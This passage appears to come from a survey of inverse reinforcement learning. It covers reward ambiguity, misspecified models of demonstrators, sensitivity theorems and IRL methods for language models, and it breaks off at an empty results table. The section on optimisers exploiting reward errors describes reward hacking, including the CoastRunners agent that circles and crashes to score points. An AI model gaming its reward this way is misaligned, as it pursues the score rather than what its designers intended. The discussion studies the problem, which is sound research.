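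It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Each episode is a game between the demonstrator and a referee who knows α:

1. The referee publishes two public keys and keeps the private ones.
2. The demonstrator makes up two random messages, encrypts one with each key and publishes the results.
3. The referee decrypts both messages and flips a coin. It then publishes a rule for each message that converts it into a single bit. On heads, the rules give one message a 0 and the other a 1. On tails, they give both messages the bit 1 − α.
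4. The demonstrator reveals one of its messages. It earns 1 for revealing a genuine message and another 1 if the message's bit equals α.

The demonstrator wrote both messages, so it can easily work out both bits. It reveals the message whose bit is α if there is one, and otherwise picks at random.

| α | Coin | Bits of the two messages | Bit of the revealed message | Bit of the secret message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
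| 0 | Heads | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Tails | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Heads | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Tails | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revealed bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever α is, so an observer learns nothing about α from it. The bit of the secret message is always the opposite of α, but the observer would have to break the encryption to read it. For a 128-bit message, trying every possibility would take up to 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. If the encryption is secure, no observer whose computing time grows polynomially with the message length can do noticeably better than guessing α, even after a polynomial number of episodes. The demonstrator earns an average of 1.5 per episode, while an observer who takes over and guesses α earns an average of 1.25.

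An observer with unlimited computing power could determine α from a single episode, so the reward isn't ambiguous. The full construction also includes an opponent who penalises predictable choices, which stops the demonstrator from signalling α through its choice of messages.

One objection is that this environment is adversarial, since the referee seems designed to frustrate the observer. People's preferences are complicated, but they aren't deliberately encrypted. Worst-case hardness is also often a poor guide to practice. For example, finding the shortest tour of many cities is intractable in general, but approximate solutions are usually good enough.

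The reply is that anyone who wants to exclude such environments should define a natural class that leaves them out but still allows other agents as sophisticated as the demonstrator. Also, the first counterexample to a general claim is usually contrived, because contrived cases are the easiest to prove. On this view, an observer in a typical environment would learn only part of the reward, but that is a conjecture the construction doesn't directly support. If public-key encryption is secure, the construction does rule out an efficient IRL algorithm that works in every efficiently computable environment. The objection seems stronger than the reply for predicting how often IRL will fail in practice.

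The demonstrator could announce α, but people usually can't state their preferences that precisely. A more promising approach is to let the observer take control in some episodes without the environment knowing. The observer then writes both messages and can work out both bits. On tails the bits match, and their common value is 1 − α. After ten episodes in control, the chance that the observer still doesn't know α is 1 in 1,024. If the referee could tell who was in control, it could make the bits differ in all of the observer's episodes and reveal nothing.

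In a proposed general version, the observer switches at random between handing control to the demonstrator, acting as the demonstrator would under each possible reward, and acting on the best estimate so far. It then compares the results to infer the reward. The proposal has no proof, and few real environments respond in exactly the same way regardless of who is acting. A social media account that either a person or an AI could be operating comes fairly close.

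## Complex rewards and imperfect demonstrators

Before an IRL algorithm processes any data, someone has to choose a reward class and a model of how the demonstrator picks actions. Misspecification, a false assumption in either choice, can be a more lasting problem than a shortage of data, because extra demonstrations may only make the algorithm more confident in a wrong reward.

### Features that coincide in the demonstrations

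The simplest reward class is a weighted sum of features that an engineer chose. Learning takes little computation because the algorithm only has to find one weight per feature, but the reward can't depend on anything the engineer left out.

Suppose a driver dislikes unpaved roads and doesn't care how wide a road is. In her town, every unpaved road is narrow and every paved road is wide. When both kinds lead to her destination, she takes the paved road on 88% of trips, which implies a reward gap of 2 under the maximum entropy model. The true weights are −2 for unpaved and 0 for narrow, but any two weights that add up to −2 predict the same behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL, starting from zero, converges to −1 for each because the two features get the same gradient at every update.

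In a second town, the choice is between a narrow paved road and a wide unpaved one.

| Features in the reward | Weights | Takes the paved road in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's true reward | −2 unpaved | 88% |
| Unpaved and narrow | −1 unpaved, −1 narrow | 50% |
| Narrow only | −2 narrow | 12% |

Leaving out the road surface gives the worst result, because the algorithm then attributes the driver's whole preference to width. More trips in the first town wouldn't help, but trips on a narrow paved road would separate the effects of surface and width if the reward class includes both.

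A neural network can learn its own features, so the engineer is less likely to leave out something important. But it can also fit coincidences in a few demonstrations. Suppose a camera records ten of the driver's choices along with 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as which road has a red car parked on it. If each detail is equally likely to point to either road, it matches all ten choices with probability 1/1,024, so on average about one detail will predict her choices perfectly. After 20 choices, that average falls to about 0.001. Google could fit a separate parameter to each road segment because it had 110 million trips, but a robot with 20 demonstrations has far less data to rule out coincidences.

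### Rewards that fail away from the demonstrations

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well learned rewards work in new situations. The simplest task was to move a point across a plane to a goal at the centre, with four demonstrations of five steps each. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the goal from every direction, but the maximum entropy methods learned one shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. That reward is enough to imitate the demonstrator, but it gives little guidance to a policy that starts somewhere new.

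Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step on the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's, using the squared error from behavioural cloning.
3. It differentiates through the policy update to find which change in the reward would have reduced that error, and changes the reward accordingly.

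Suppose the policy steers at 0, the demonstrator steers at 1, and each policy update moves the policy's steering by 0.1 times the slope of the reward. After one update, a flat reward leaves the squared error at 1, while a slope of 2 moves the steering to 0.2 and reduces the squared error to 0.64. The algorithm makes the reward steeper to reduce this error. It also learns from states the policy visits while exploring, so the reward has to be informative there too.

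From new starting points, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.36 for exact maximum entropy IRL and 0.53 for AIRL, the adversarial method designed to recover a reward. There were only three runs, and the standard errors for maximum entropy IRL and AIRL are larger than their averages. AIRL's reward also peaked close to the goal but did little to help a new policy get there. With three times as much training, its policy reached 0.08.

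Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm that has to reach a given point. They provided 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20 cm cube, and tested on cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm. The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the training cube. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| What was transferred | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
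| AIRL's reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL's policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL's policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL's policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Behavioural cloning's policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the 40 cm cube, both learned rewards did much better than any transferred policy, which supports the old claim that rewards transfer better than policies. But the comparison favours rewards, because a new policy was trained on each reward in the test setting, while the transferred policies got no further training. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward lost its advantage completely.

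BC-IRL's result there is encouraging, though it varied by 16 percentage points across three runs. The task is also easy to describe with a simple reward, the distance from the robot's hand to the target. Because BC-IRL differentiates through the policy update, it can't use several popular reinforcement learning algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, whose policy updates don't use the reward directly.

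### How optimisers exploit errors in the reward

The rewards in those experiments were too low outside the demonstrations. A reward that is too high somewhere can be more dangerous, because an optimiser moves towards high rewards whether or not they are correct.

Suppose the demonstrated behaviour is worth 3 and its learned reward is also 3. All the alternatives are worth 0, but the learned reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With ten alternatives, the chance that at least one has a higher learned reward than the demonstrated behaviour is 1.3%. With 1,000 alternatives, it is 74%. When this happens, a perfect optimiser chooses an alternative worth 0 over the demonstrated behaviour. A weaker optimiser that considered only ten of the 1,000 alternatives would usually do better.

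During IRL training, the outer loop corrects many errors in the learned reward. If the policy finds a state with too high a reward and keeps going there, its behaviour no longer matches the demonstrations, and the next update lowers the reward of that state. This correction stops when training ends, so using the reward with a stronger optimiser, or in an environment with new states, may reveal errors that the original policy never reached.

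In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement learning agent got a high score by going in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course. This well-known example illustrates the mechanism, but the reward was written by hand, so it doesn't show how often the same mechanism affects learned rewards.

Giving every unfamiliar state a low reward could reduce the danger, but the X-shaped rewards generalised badly because they did more or less that. The reward has to be conservative in unfamiliar states without being equally low in all of them, which requires some knowledge of what makes a state good.

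### Rewards that depend on history

In the standard setting, a reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a courier turns left at a junction to collect a parcel and right at the same junction to deliver it. If the state records only her position, she appears to turn each way half the time. Maximum entropy IRL then infers that she values the two turns equally, even though she has a strong preference each time.

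Adding "has the parcel" to the state solves this problem, and in principle the state could include the courier's whole history. But adding 20 such yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by about a million, and somebody has to know which facts matter. Gleave and Toyer note that the original theory of maximum causal entropy IRL covers features of whole trajectories. However, the efficient backward recursion works only with features that add up step by step.

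### Rewards for rare events

If a hazard appears on one trip in 10,000, a set of 5,000 demonstrations has a 61% chance of not including it. Demonstrators also avoid disasters on purpose, so there may be the least data on the outcomes that matter most.

An observer can sometimes infer how bad an event would be from the demonstrator's precautions, even if the event never happens. At the freeway ramp, for example, the driver's braking showed that she would give up more than 600 seconds to avoid a collision. This inference depends on knowing that the risk was 1 in 200. If the observer believed it was 1 in 2,000, the same decision would imply that she would give up more than 6,000 seconds. The driver might also misjudge the risk, in which case her behaviour reflects her beliefs as well as her reward.

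### How demonstrators choose

An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes random mistakes, but larger ones less often. She takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of the best policy and a higher β means less noise. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses a similar formula, but its Q-values also account for randomness in her later choices.

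Under the Boltzmann model, if a driver takes the left of two routes on 80% of trips, the left route's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2)/β = 1.39/β.

| Assumed β | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

The model of an optimal demonstrator allows only one explanation for the same data, which is that she doesn't care which route she takes.

A wrong β often does no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that it leaves the ranking of all policies in the original environment unchanged. In the table, for example, the wrong β only rescales the reward.

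The noise level matters more when it varies between decisions. Suppose the driver chooses routes with β = 1 but concentrates harder at the freeway ramp, where β = 4. If she brakes 80% of the time there, the true gap between braking and holding her speed is 0.35. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout would infer a gap of 1.39, overstating that preference fourfold relative to her preference between routes.

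A systematically biased demonstrator makes mistakes that tend in the same direction, so they don't average out. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that extensive research supports hyperbolic discounting as a better model of people than the exponential discounting that most IRL assumes.

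Suppose a commuter can drive, which gives her comfort worth 6 at once, or cycle, which makes her feel better the next day by an amount worth 10. If she discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t, cycling is worth 10/2 = 5 to her in the morning, so she drives. Ten days in advance, driving is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and cycling 10/12 = 0.83, so she plans to cycle. No exponential discount factor γ explains both choices, because driving in the morning requires γ below 0.6 and planning to cycle requires γ above 0.6. An observer who watched only her mornings and assumed γ = 0.95 would conclude that cycling was worth at most 6.3 to her, instead of 10.

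A demonstrator's ignorance has a similar effect. Suppose a shortcut would give a driver 2 more units of reward than her usual route, but she has never heard of it. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 assumes she knows about the shortcut and gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ that she would still take her usual route 20 times in a row, so an algorithm using that model infers that she prefers her usual route. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that wrong assumptions about a demonstrator's available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

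### Can simplicity separate reward from irrationality?

One response is to infer the demonstrator's biases along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all her biases. Their argument has six steps:

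1. Any reward fits any behaviour if it is combined with a suitable planner. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. So behaviour alone rules out no reward, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.
2. A natural way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward.
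3. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no planner–reward pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
4. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that simply outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that considers only the immediate reward.
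5. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.
6. A realistic pair also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how large they were. It therefore needs more information than the absurd pairs.

Step 5 implies that a driver who brakes at the ramp may dislike collisions and choose well, or may want collisions but choose as badly as possible. We can't determine which explanation is right by choosing the simpler one.

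Steps 3 and 4 are less intuitive because a good theory of a person makes her behaviour easier to describe. But the absurd pairs can use the same theory. A program can contain a realistic planner and reward, use them to compute the policy, and then output zero as the person's "real" reward. If the realistic pair needs 1,000 more bits than the absurd one, a simplicity prior makes the realistic pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

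Step 1 is trivial to prove, but steps 4 and 5 hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since somebody could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program. Step 6 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and may change their own answers when the questions are reordered. The first five steps are enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

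### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. People constantly judge what others want and where others went wrong. Their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. An algorithm could start from similar assumptions and learn the rest from data.

Even modest assumptions rule out some of the absurd explanations. Suppose only that the person does better by her own reward than someone acting at random. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because nobody would do better than random under it. It also rules out the opposite of any reward under which she beats random, because she would do worse than random under it. It does not rule out a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Ruling that out takes a further assumption, such as that she cares about outcomes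 rather than the actions themselves.

Another approach is to watch people in tasks where the experimenter already knows the reward, learn what mistakes they make, and use that knowledge to infer the reward in tasks where it is unknown. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in both. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges. Asking people what they want also helps, although taking their answers at face value is an assumption.

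The argument therefore shows that IRL fails when it relies on behaviour and simplicity alone, but not that it must fail when given reasonable assumptions. Whether it fails then depends on how accurate those assumptions have to be.

### How small errors in the behaviour model affect the reward

Skalse and Abate study how much an inferred reward differs from the true one when the observer has unlimited data but uses the wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour. The observer infers a reward that would produce the observed policy if the model were right.

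Their 2022 paper uses two standards for the learned reward. The stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and the weaker requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, any error in that assumption can make the learned reward fail both standards. The table shows their results for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality.

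| What the observer gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The noise level | Yes | Yes |
| The formula for her choices, although in every state she takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The result in the second row is favorable for IRL because the demonstrator's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as she usually gets each decision right. The commuter who drives every morning doesn't meet this condition.

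*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct transition probabilities doesn't guarantee a learned reward close to the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a reward learned under these conditions would have similar optimal policies to the true one. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so rewards at that distance are roughly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

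The corridors from the section on reward ambiguity show how this can happen. The demonstrator uses a discount factor of 0.9 and turns left towards G. The left route is worth 0.9, and the right route, which leads through N to X, is worth 0. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and infers a reward of 1 for G, −89 for N and 100 for X. The right route is then worth −89 + 0.89 × 100 = 0 and the left route 0.89, so the inferred reward explains the left turn. But with the correct factor of 0.9, the right route is worth −89 + 90 = 1 and the left route 0.9, so turning right is better under the inferred reward.

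This is potential shaping with the wrong discount factor, so the large rewards no longer cancel exactly. Rewards that depend on random outcomes can cause a similar problem. Suppose an action earns 100 if a coin lands heads and −100 if it lands tails. The average reward is 0 if the coin is fair, but 2 if the probability of heads is 0.51.

Small errors in the observed policy can also greatly change the inferred reward. If a driver takes the left route on 50.05% of trips, the Boltzmann model implies that she prefers left, but if she takes it on 49.95%, the model implies the opposite preference. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take millions of trips. Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness affects every behaviour model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

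These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The last example needs a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. For one who takes the left route on 80% of trips, a drop to 79% lowers the inferred gap only from 1.39 to 1.32. The corridor example needs rewards about 100 times larger than the one that matters, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards would not choose them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward class might remove such cases, but the restricted class still has to contain the true reward.

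The theorems are a good reason to test a learned reward before trusting it, but experiments suggest that improving the behaviour model is still worth the effort. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan tried many models from psychology and found that wrong ones could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

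Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, not a model of how people make mistakes. The shortfall is the difference between the best possible total reward and what the demonstrator earned. The feasible set contains all the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within its limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

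Suppose a journey has two legs, each with a main road and a shortcut whose reward is 0.5 higher. One driver knows only the first leg's shortcut and another knows only the second's, so each earns 0.5 less than the best possible journey. Across their pooled trips, the drivers take each shortcut half the time, so maximum entropy IRL assigns the shortcuts no extra reward.

With a limit of 0.5 for each driver, the feasible set excludes rewards under which either shortcut is worth more than 0.5, but it still includes rewards under which both are worth zero or even −0.5. From this set, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy known to be worse. If the baseline always takes the main road, each shortcut is worth 0.5 under the chosen reward. The best policy for that reward takes both shortcuts, which neither driver did.

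The baseline therefore matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues suggest a random policy if nothing better is available. In this example, though, a random policy takes each shortcut half the time, as the two drivers do on average, so it would not help choose a reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the problem. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew the right action at just one portal, and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL.

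They also tested a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing. These are good results, but in both tests the demonstrators covered each other's gaps in knowledge. Real demonstrators often share the same gaps, and no method of combining them can find the missing knowledge in their behaviour.

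The limits on the shortfall are also hard to set. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high leaves many wrong rewards in the set. When the right values are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, which requires some other way to measure success. They also offer an optional penalty on rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal. This reduces the risk of exploitation, but it would penalize the true reward if the best action had never been demonstrated.

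### When the learner can't copy the demonstrator

Sometimes the problem is the learner's own limitations. A robot may have weaker motors than the person it imitates, or lack a sensor for something she can see. The robot then cannot match her behaviour, and the reward that brings it closest to doing so may not be the one she was pursuing.

Suppose a driver averages 10 metres per second with no jolts. The learner's car can average only 6 metres per second without jolts, or 8 with four jolts per trip. Maximum entropy IRL keeps raising the weight on speed and lowering the weight on jolts, because the learner is always slower than the driver and averages more jolts. The weights never settle, but the learner's behaviour does, and it ends up choosing the faster option on 40% of trips.

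That compromise does not depend on how much the driver minds jolts. If the engineer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the gap in speed becomes a larger number, and the learner always takes the faster option. Limiting the size of the weights would stop them from growing, but the result would still depend on the units.

A better approach is to infer the reward using a model of the driver's own car, and then plan with the learner's car. The learner must then transfer the reward to a different car instead of just imitating the driver, so all the ambiguity in the reward matters again. The demonstrations can't show how the driver weighs speed against smoothness, because her car is both fast and smooth and she never had to choose between them.

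## Language models: imitation, comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning

A language model's environment consists of text, which removes several of the obstacles to IRL that arise with robots and road users, but not the largest ones. Developers also already train language models with two strong alternatives to IRL, imitation and rewards learned from human judgements.

### Text as a decision process

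Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. If the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is always "The capital of France is Paris". The episode ends when the model produces an end marker.

The learner therefore has no dynamics to discover, and the average over next states in the soft Bellman recursion becomes a single value. Resets are also easy, because a language model can continue from the first half of a demonstrated answer when given that half as input. Appending a token works the same way for every prompt, which removes much of the worry that a Q-function is tied to one environment's dynamics. All this is true of a single reply, but if the model talks with a person or uses software tools, it can't predict the response with certainty.

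Text has an enormous number of states because every sequence of tokens leads to a different one, forming a tree like the one in the exponential lower bound. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The problem is manageable only because pretraining, in which the model imitates a huge amount of existing text, gives it a policy that already favours sensible continuations. Generating text is also slow, because the model produces one token at a time.

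Rewards are still ambiguous for language models. Potential shaping can move reward from one token to another without changing the best policy. Even if the reward scores only complete answers, adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

### Three ways to learn from people

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning for language models. It raises the probability of each token in the demonstrated answers. The text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel, without generating anything or learning a reward.

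The second route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices. It usually maximises

log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(other answer)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

If the reward model gives the preferred answer a reward of 1 and the other 0.2, it predicts that people choose the preferred answer with probability σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The gradient raises the first reward and lowers the second, each with a weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Both answers are in the dataset, so this step requires no policy. After fitting the reward model, developers optimise the language model against it.

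The third route is IRL from demonstrations. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive its gradient for a model that answers questions. They start from a reference model π_ref and penalise the trained model for moving away from it, with strength β. The best policy for a reward r is then

π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q),

where q is the question, a is the answer, and Z(q) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To make the expert's answers as likely as possible, the reward has to follow

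gradient = (1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers).

These are the same two terms as in maximum entropy IRL, and the second requires answers from the best policy for the current reward. In practice, Cai and colleagues use answers from the current policy instead and alternate small updates to the policy and the reward, as single-loop methods do.

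Learning from comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning differ in the normalising sum. When a person picks the better of two answers, the model of their choice sums over only those two. Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as the expert's choice over everything else that could have been written, so its sum runs over all possible texts and can only be estimated by sampling.

| Route | Human data | Needed for each reward update | Policy optimisation |
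|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | No reward to update | None |
| RLHF | Comparisons | Scores for two stored answers | After fitting the reward |
| IRL | Demonstrations | New answers from the current policy | Throughout training |

### What comparisons cost

RLHF avoids the inner loop by relying on more human work. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and close calls provide much less. If two summaries differ in reward by 0.2, people should prefer the better one 55% of the time. Using that pair alone, distinguishing this preference from a coin flip at two standard errors would take about 400 comparisons. A reward model needs fewer comparisons per pair because it pools data from many pairs, but Cai and colleagues still call collecting preferences time-consuming and expensive.

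The other drawback is that errors in the reward last longer. IRL keeps correcting the reward as the policy changes, but a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons stays the same, and optimisation can move the policy towards answers unlike any that people compared. To limit this problem, developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes or penalise the policy for moving far from the reference model, though the penalty also limits how much the policy can improve.

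Learning from comparisons also assumes a model of human choice, the Boltzmann model with two options. If raters consistently favour longer answers, the reward model will score them higher. Still, comparisons can include bad answers that no expert would write, so they provide information about kinds of answers that demonstrations leave out.

A reward model may also have an easier task than the policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to give correct answers clearly higher rewards than wrong ones without learning to produce correct answers efficiently. This result is encouraging for both RLHF and IRL, but it doesn't show whether demonstrations alone are enough to learn such a reward.

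### Imitation with one extra term

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL could replace supervised fine-tuning. They rewrote IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function in place of a separate reward, so that its loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(a | s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss, and setting λ to 0 gives plain imitation. The second term is a squared temporal-difference term, which compares values at successive steps. Since V(s) + log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a), the expression in brackets is the reward that the Q-function implies. A higher λ therefore penalises large implied rewards more heavily.

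The extra term also connects each token to the rest of the text. Adding 3 to the Q-value of every possible token in one state leaves the token probabilities, and therefore the likelihood loss, unchanged. But it also raises V(s) by 3 and changes the squared terms for the tokens before and after that state. Training pushes the Q-value of each demonstrated token towards the discounted value of the state it leads to, which depends on later tokens.

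A small example suggests why this might make the output more varied. Suppose a question has two acceptable one-token answers, after which the episode ends with a value of 0. Experts give the first answer 80% of the time. With λ = 0, the best fit is also 80%. With λ = 0.1 it is 76%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 68%, because a stronger preference for one answer requires larger rewards.

The loss uses only the demonstrations, so this version of IQ-Learn can run offline, without generating any text during training. GAIL, the adversarial method, has to keep generating answers for its discriminator. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the time for each operation, in milliseconds, on three sizes of the T5 language model:

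| Operation | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating a batch of text | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Offline IQ-Learn took 4% longer than supervised fine-tuning on the smallest model, 44% longer on the middle one and 31% longer on the largest. GAIL, including generation time, took roughly three to six times as long. These times depend heavily on hardware and code, but the offline method's advantage over GAIL is large enough that it would probably hold on other equipment.

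### Accuracy, diversity and the learned reward

The experiments used T5 and PaLM2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TLDR), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and translating from English to German (WMT22). Wulfmeier and colleagues report small but notable gains in task performance over supervised fine-tuning, and a larger gain in diversity, which they measured by how little a model's answers resembled each other. Adding an entropy bonus to supervised fine-tuning also increased diversity but sharply reduced accuracy.

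The translation experiments test λ in the most detail. The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Plain imitation scored 32.3 on the test set, while the seven positive values of λ scored between 33.7 and 35.7. The value that did best on separate development data, 0.5, scored 34.6 on the test set. Most of the gain appeared at λ = 0.05, so the method doesn't seem to need careful tuning on this task.

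The extra term helped most when the dataset was small or the answers were long. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, supervised fine-tuning began to overfit and its performance fell during training, but IQ-Learn's did not.

GAIL was much harder to use. On T5, it needed to start from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and on XSUM it did considerably better with the likelihood loss added. On PaLM2, Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very difficult to stabilise. One reason is the bias towards long or short episodes, which is worse here because a language model can stop at any point. On XSUM, where the rewards were positive, the model often wrote until it reached the length limit.

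Generating text during training made IQ-Learn's outputs more diverse but only slightly more accurate. The small gain in accuracy is surprising if rollouts are IRL's main protection against compounding errors. To explain it, Wulfmeier and colleagues built a toy environment in which an agent moves along a row and slips off it 10% of the time. When the agent could climb back, learning from its own rollouts raised the success rate by over 11%. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case, because a model can't delete a token it has written.

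They also checked whether the implied rewards agreed with each task's usual measure of quality, using a version of IQ-Learn that trains partly on the model's own answers. The rank correlation was 0.64 with one measure of summary quality on TLDR, 0.43 with BLEU on WMT22, and 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K. The correlations for plain imitation were all close to zero.

This is good evidence that the reward captures something about the task. But the measures for summaries and translations compare an answer with a reference text, so a reward for resembling the demonstrations would also correlate well with them. The correlation was weakest on GSM8K, the only task in this test with an objectively correct answer. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that accuracy on GSM8K is hard to learn because it depends only on the final number in the answer.

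### Learning to reason from finished answers

Since then, much of the work on IRL for language models has turned to reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. No such program exists for a poem or a financial analysis, although experts have written plenty of examples.

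Supervised fine-tuning fits this problem badly because most examples contain an answer without the reasoning behind it. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible to compute. With IRL, a model can write its own reasoning and receive a reward for the answer.

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer next to the expert's, without labels, reasons about both, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. Each training round has four steps:

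1. The policy writes several answers to each question.
2. The critic compares each one with the expert's answer. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.
3. The critic judges another set of pairs, half from this round and half from earlier ones. It earns 1 for identifying the expert and, in the mathematics tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
4. A single reinforcement learning update improves the model in both roles.

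The tie option helps once the policy becomes good. If the two answers are equally good, a critic that has to choose between them is right half the time, so the policy gets 1 or 0 by chance, which only adds noise. The critic averages 0.5 by guessing but gets 0.55 for a tie, so it does better to declare a tie, and the policy then gets a steady 0.6. After about 150 training steps, the critic was declaring ties in around 70% of cases.

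Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The poetry score is how often GPT-5, as judge, preferred the model's poem to the human poet's original. The table shows percentages, and the fourth column gives the best result among three other methods that use no verifier.

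| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
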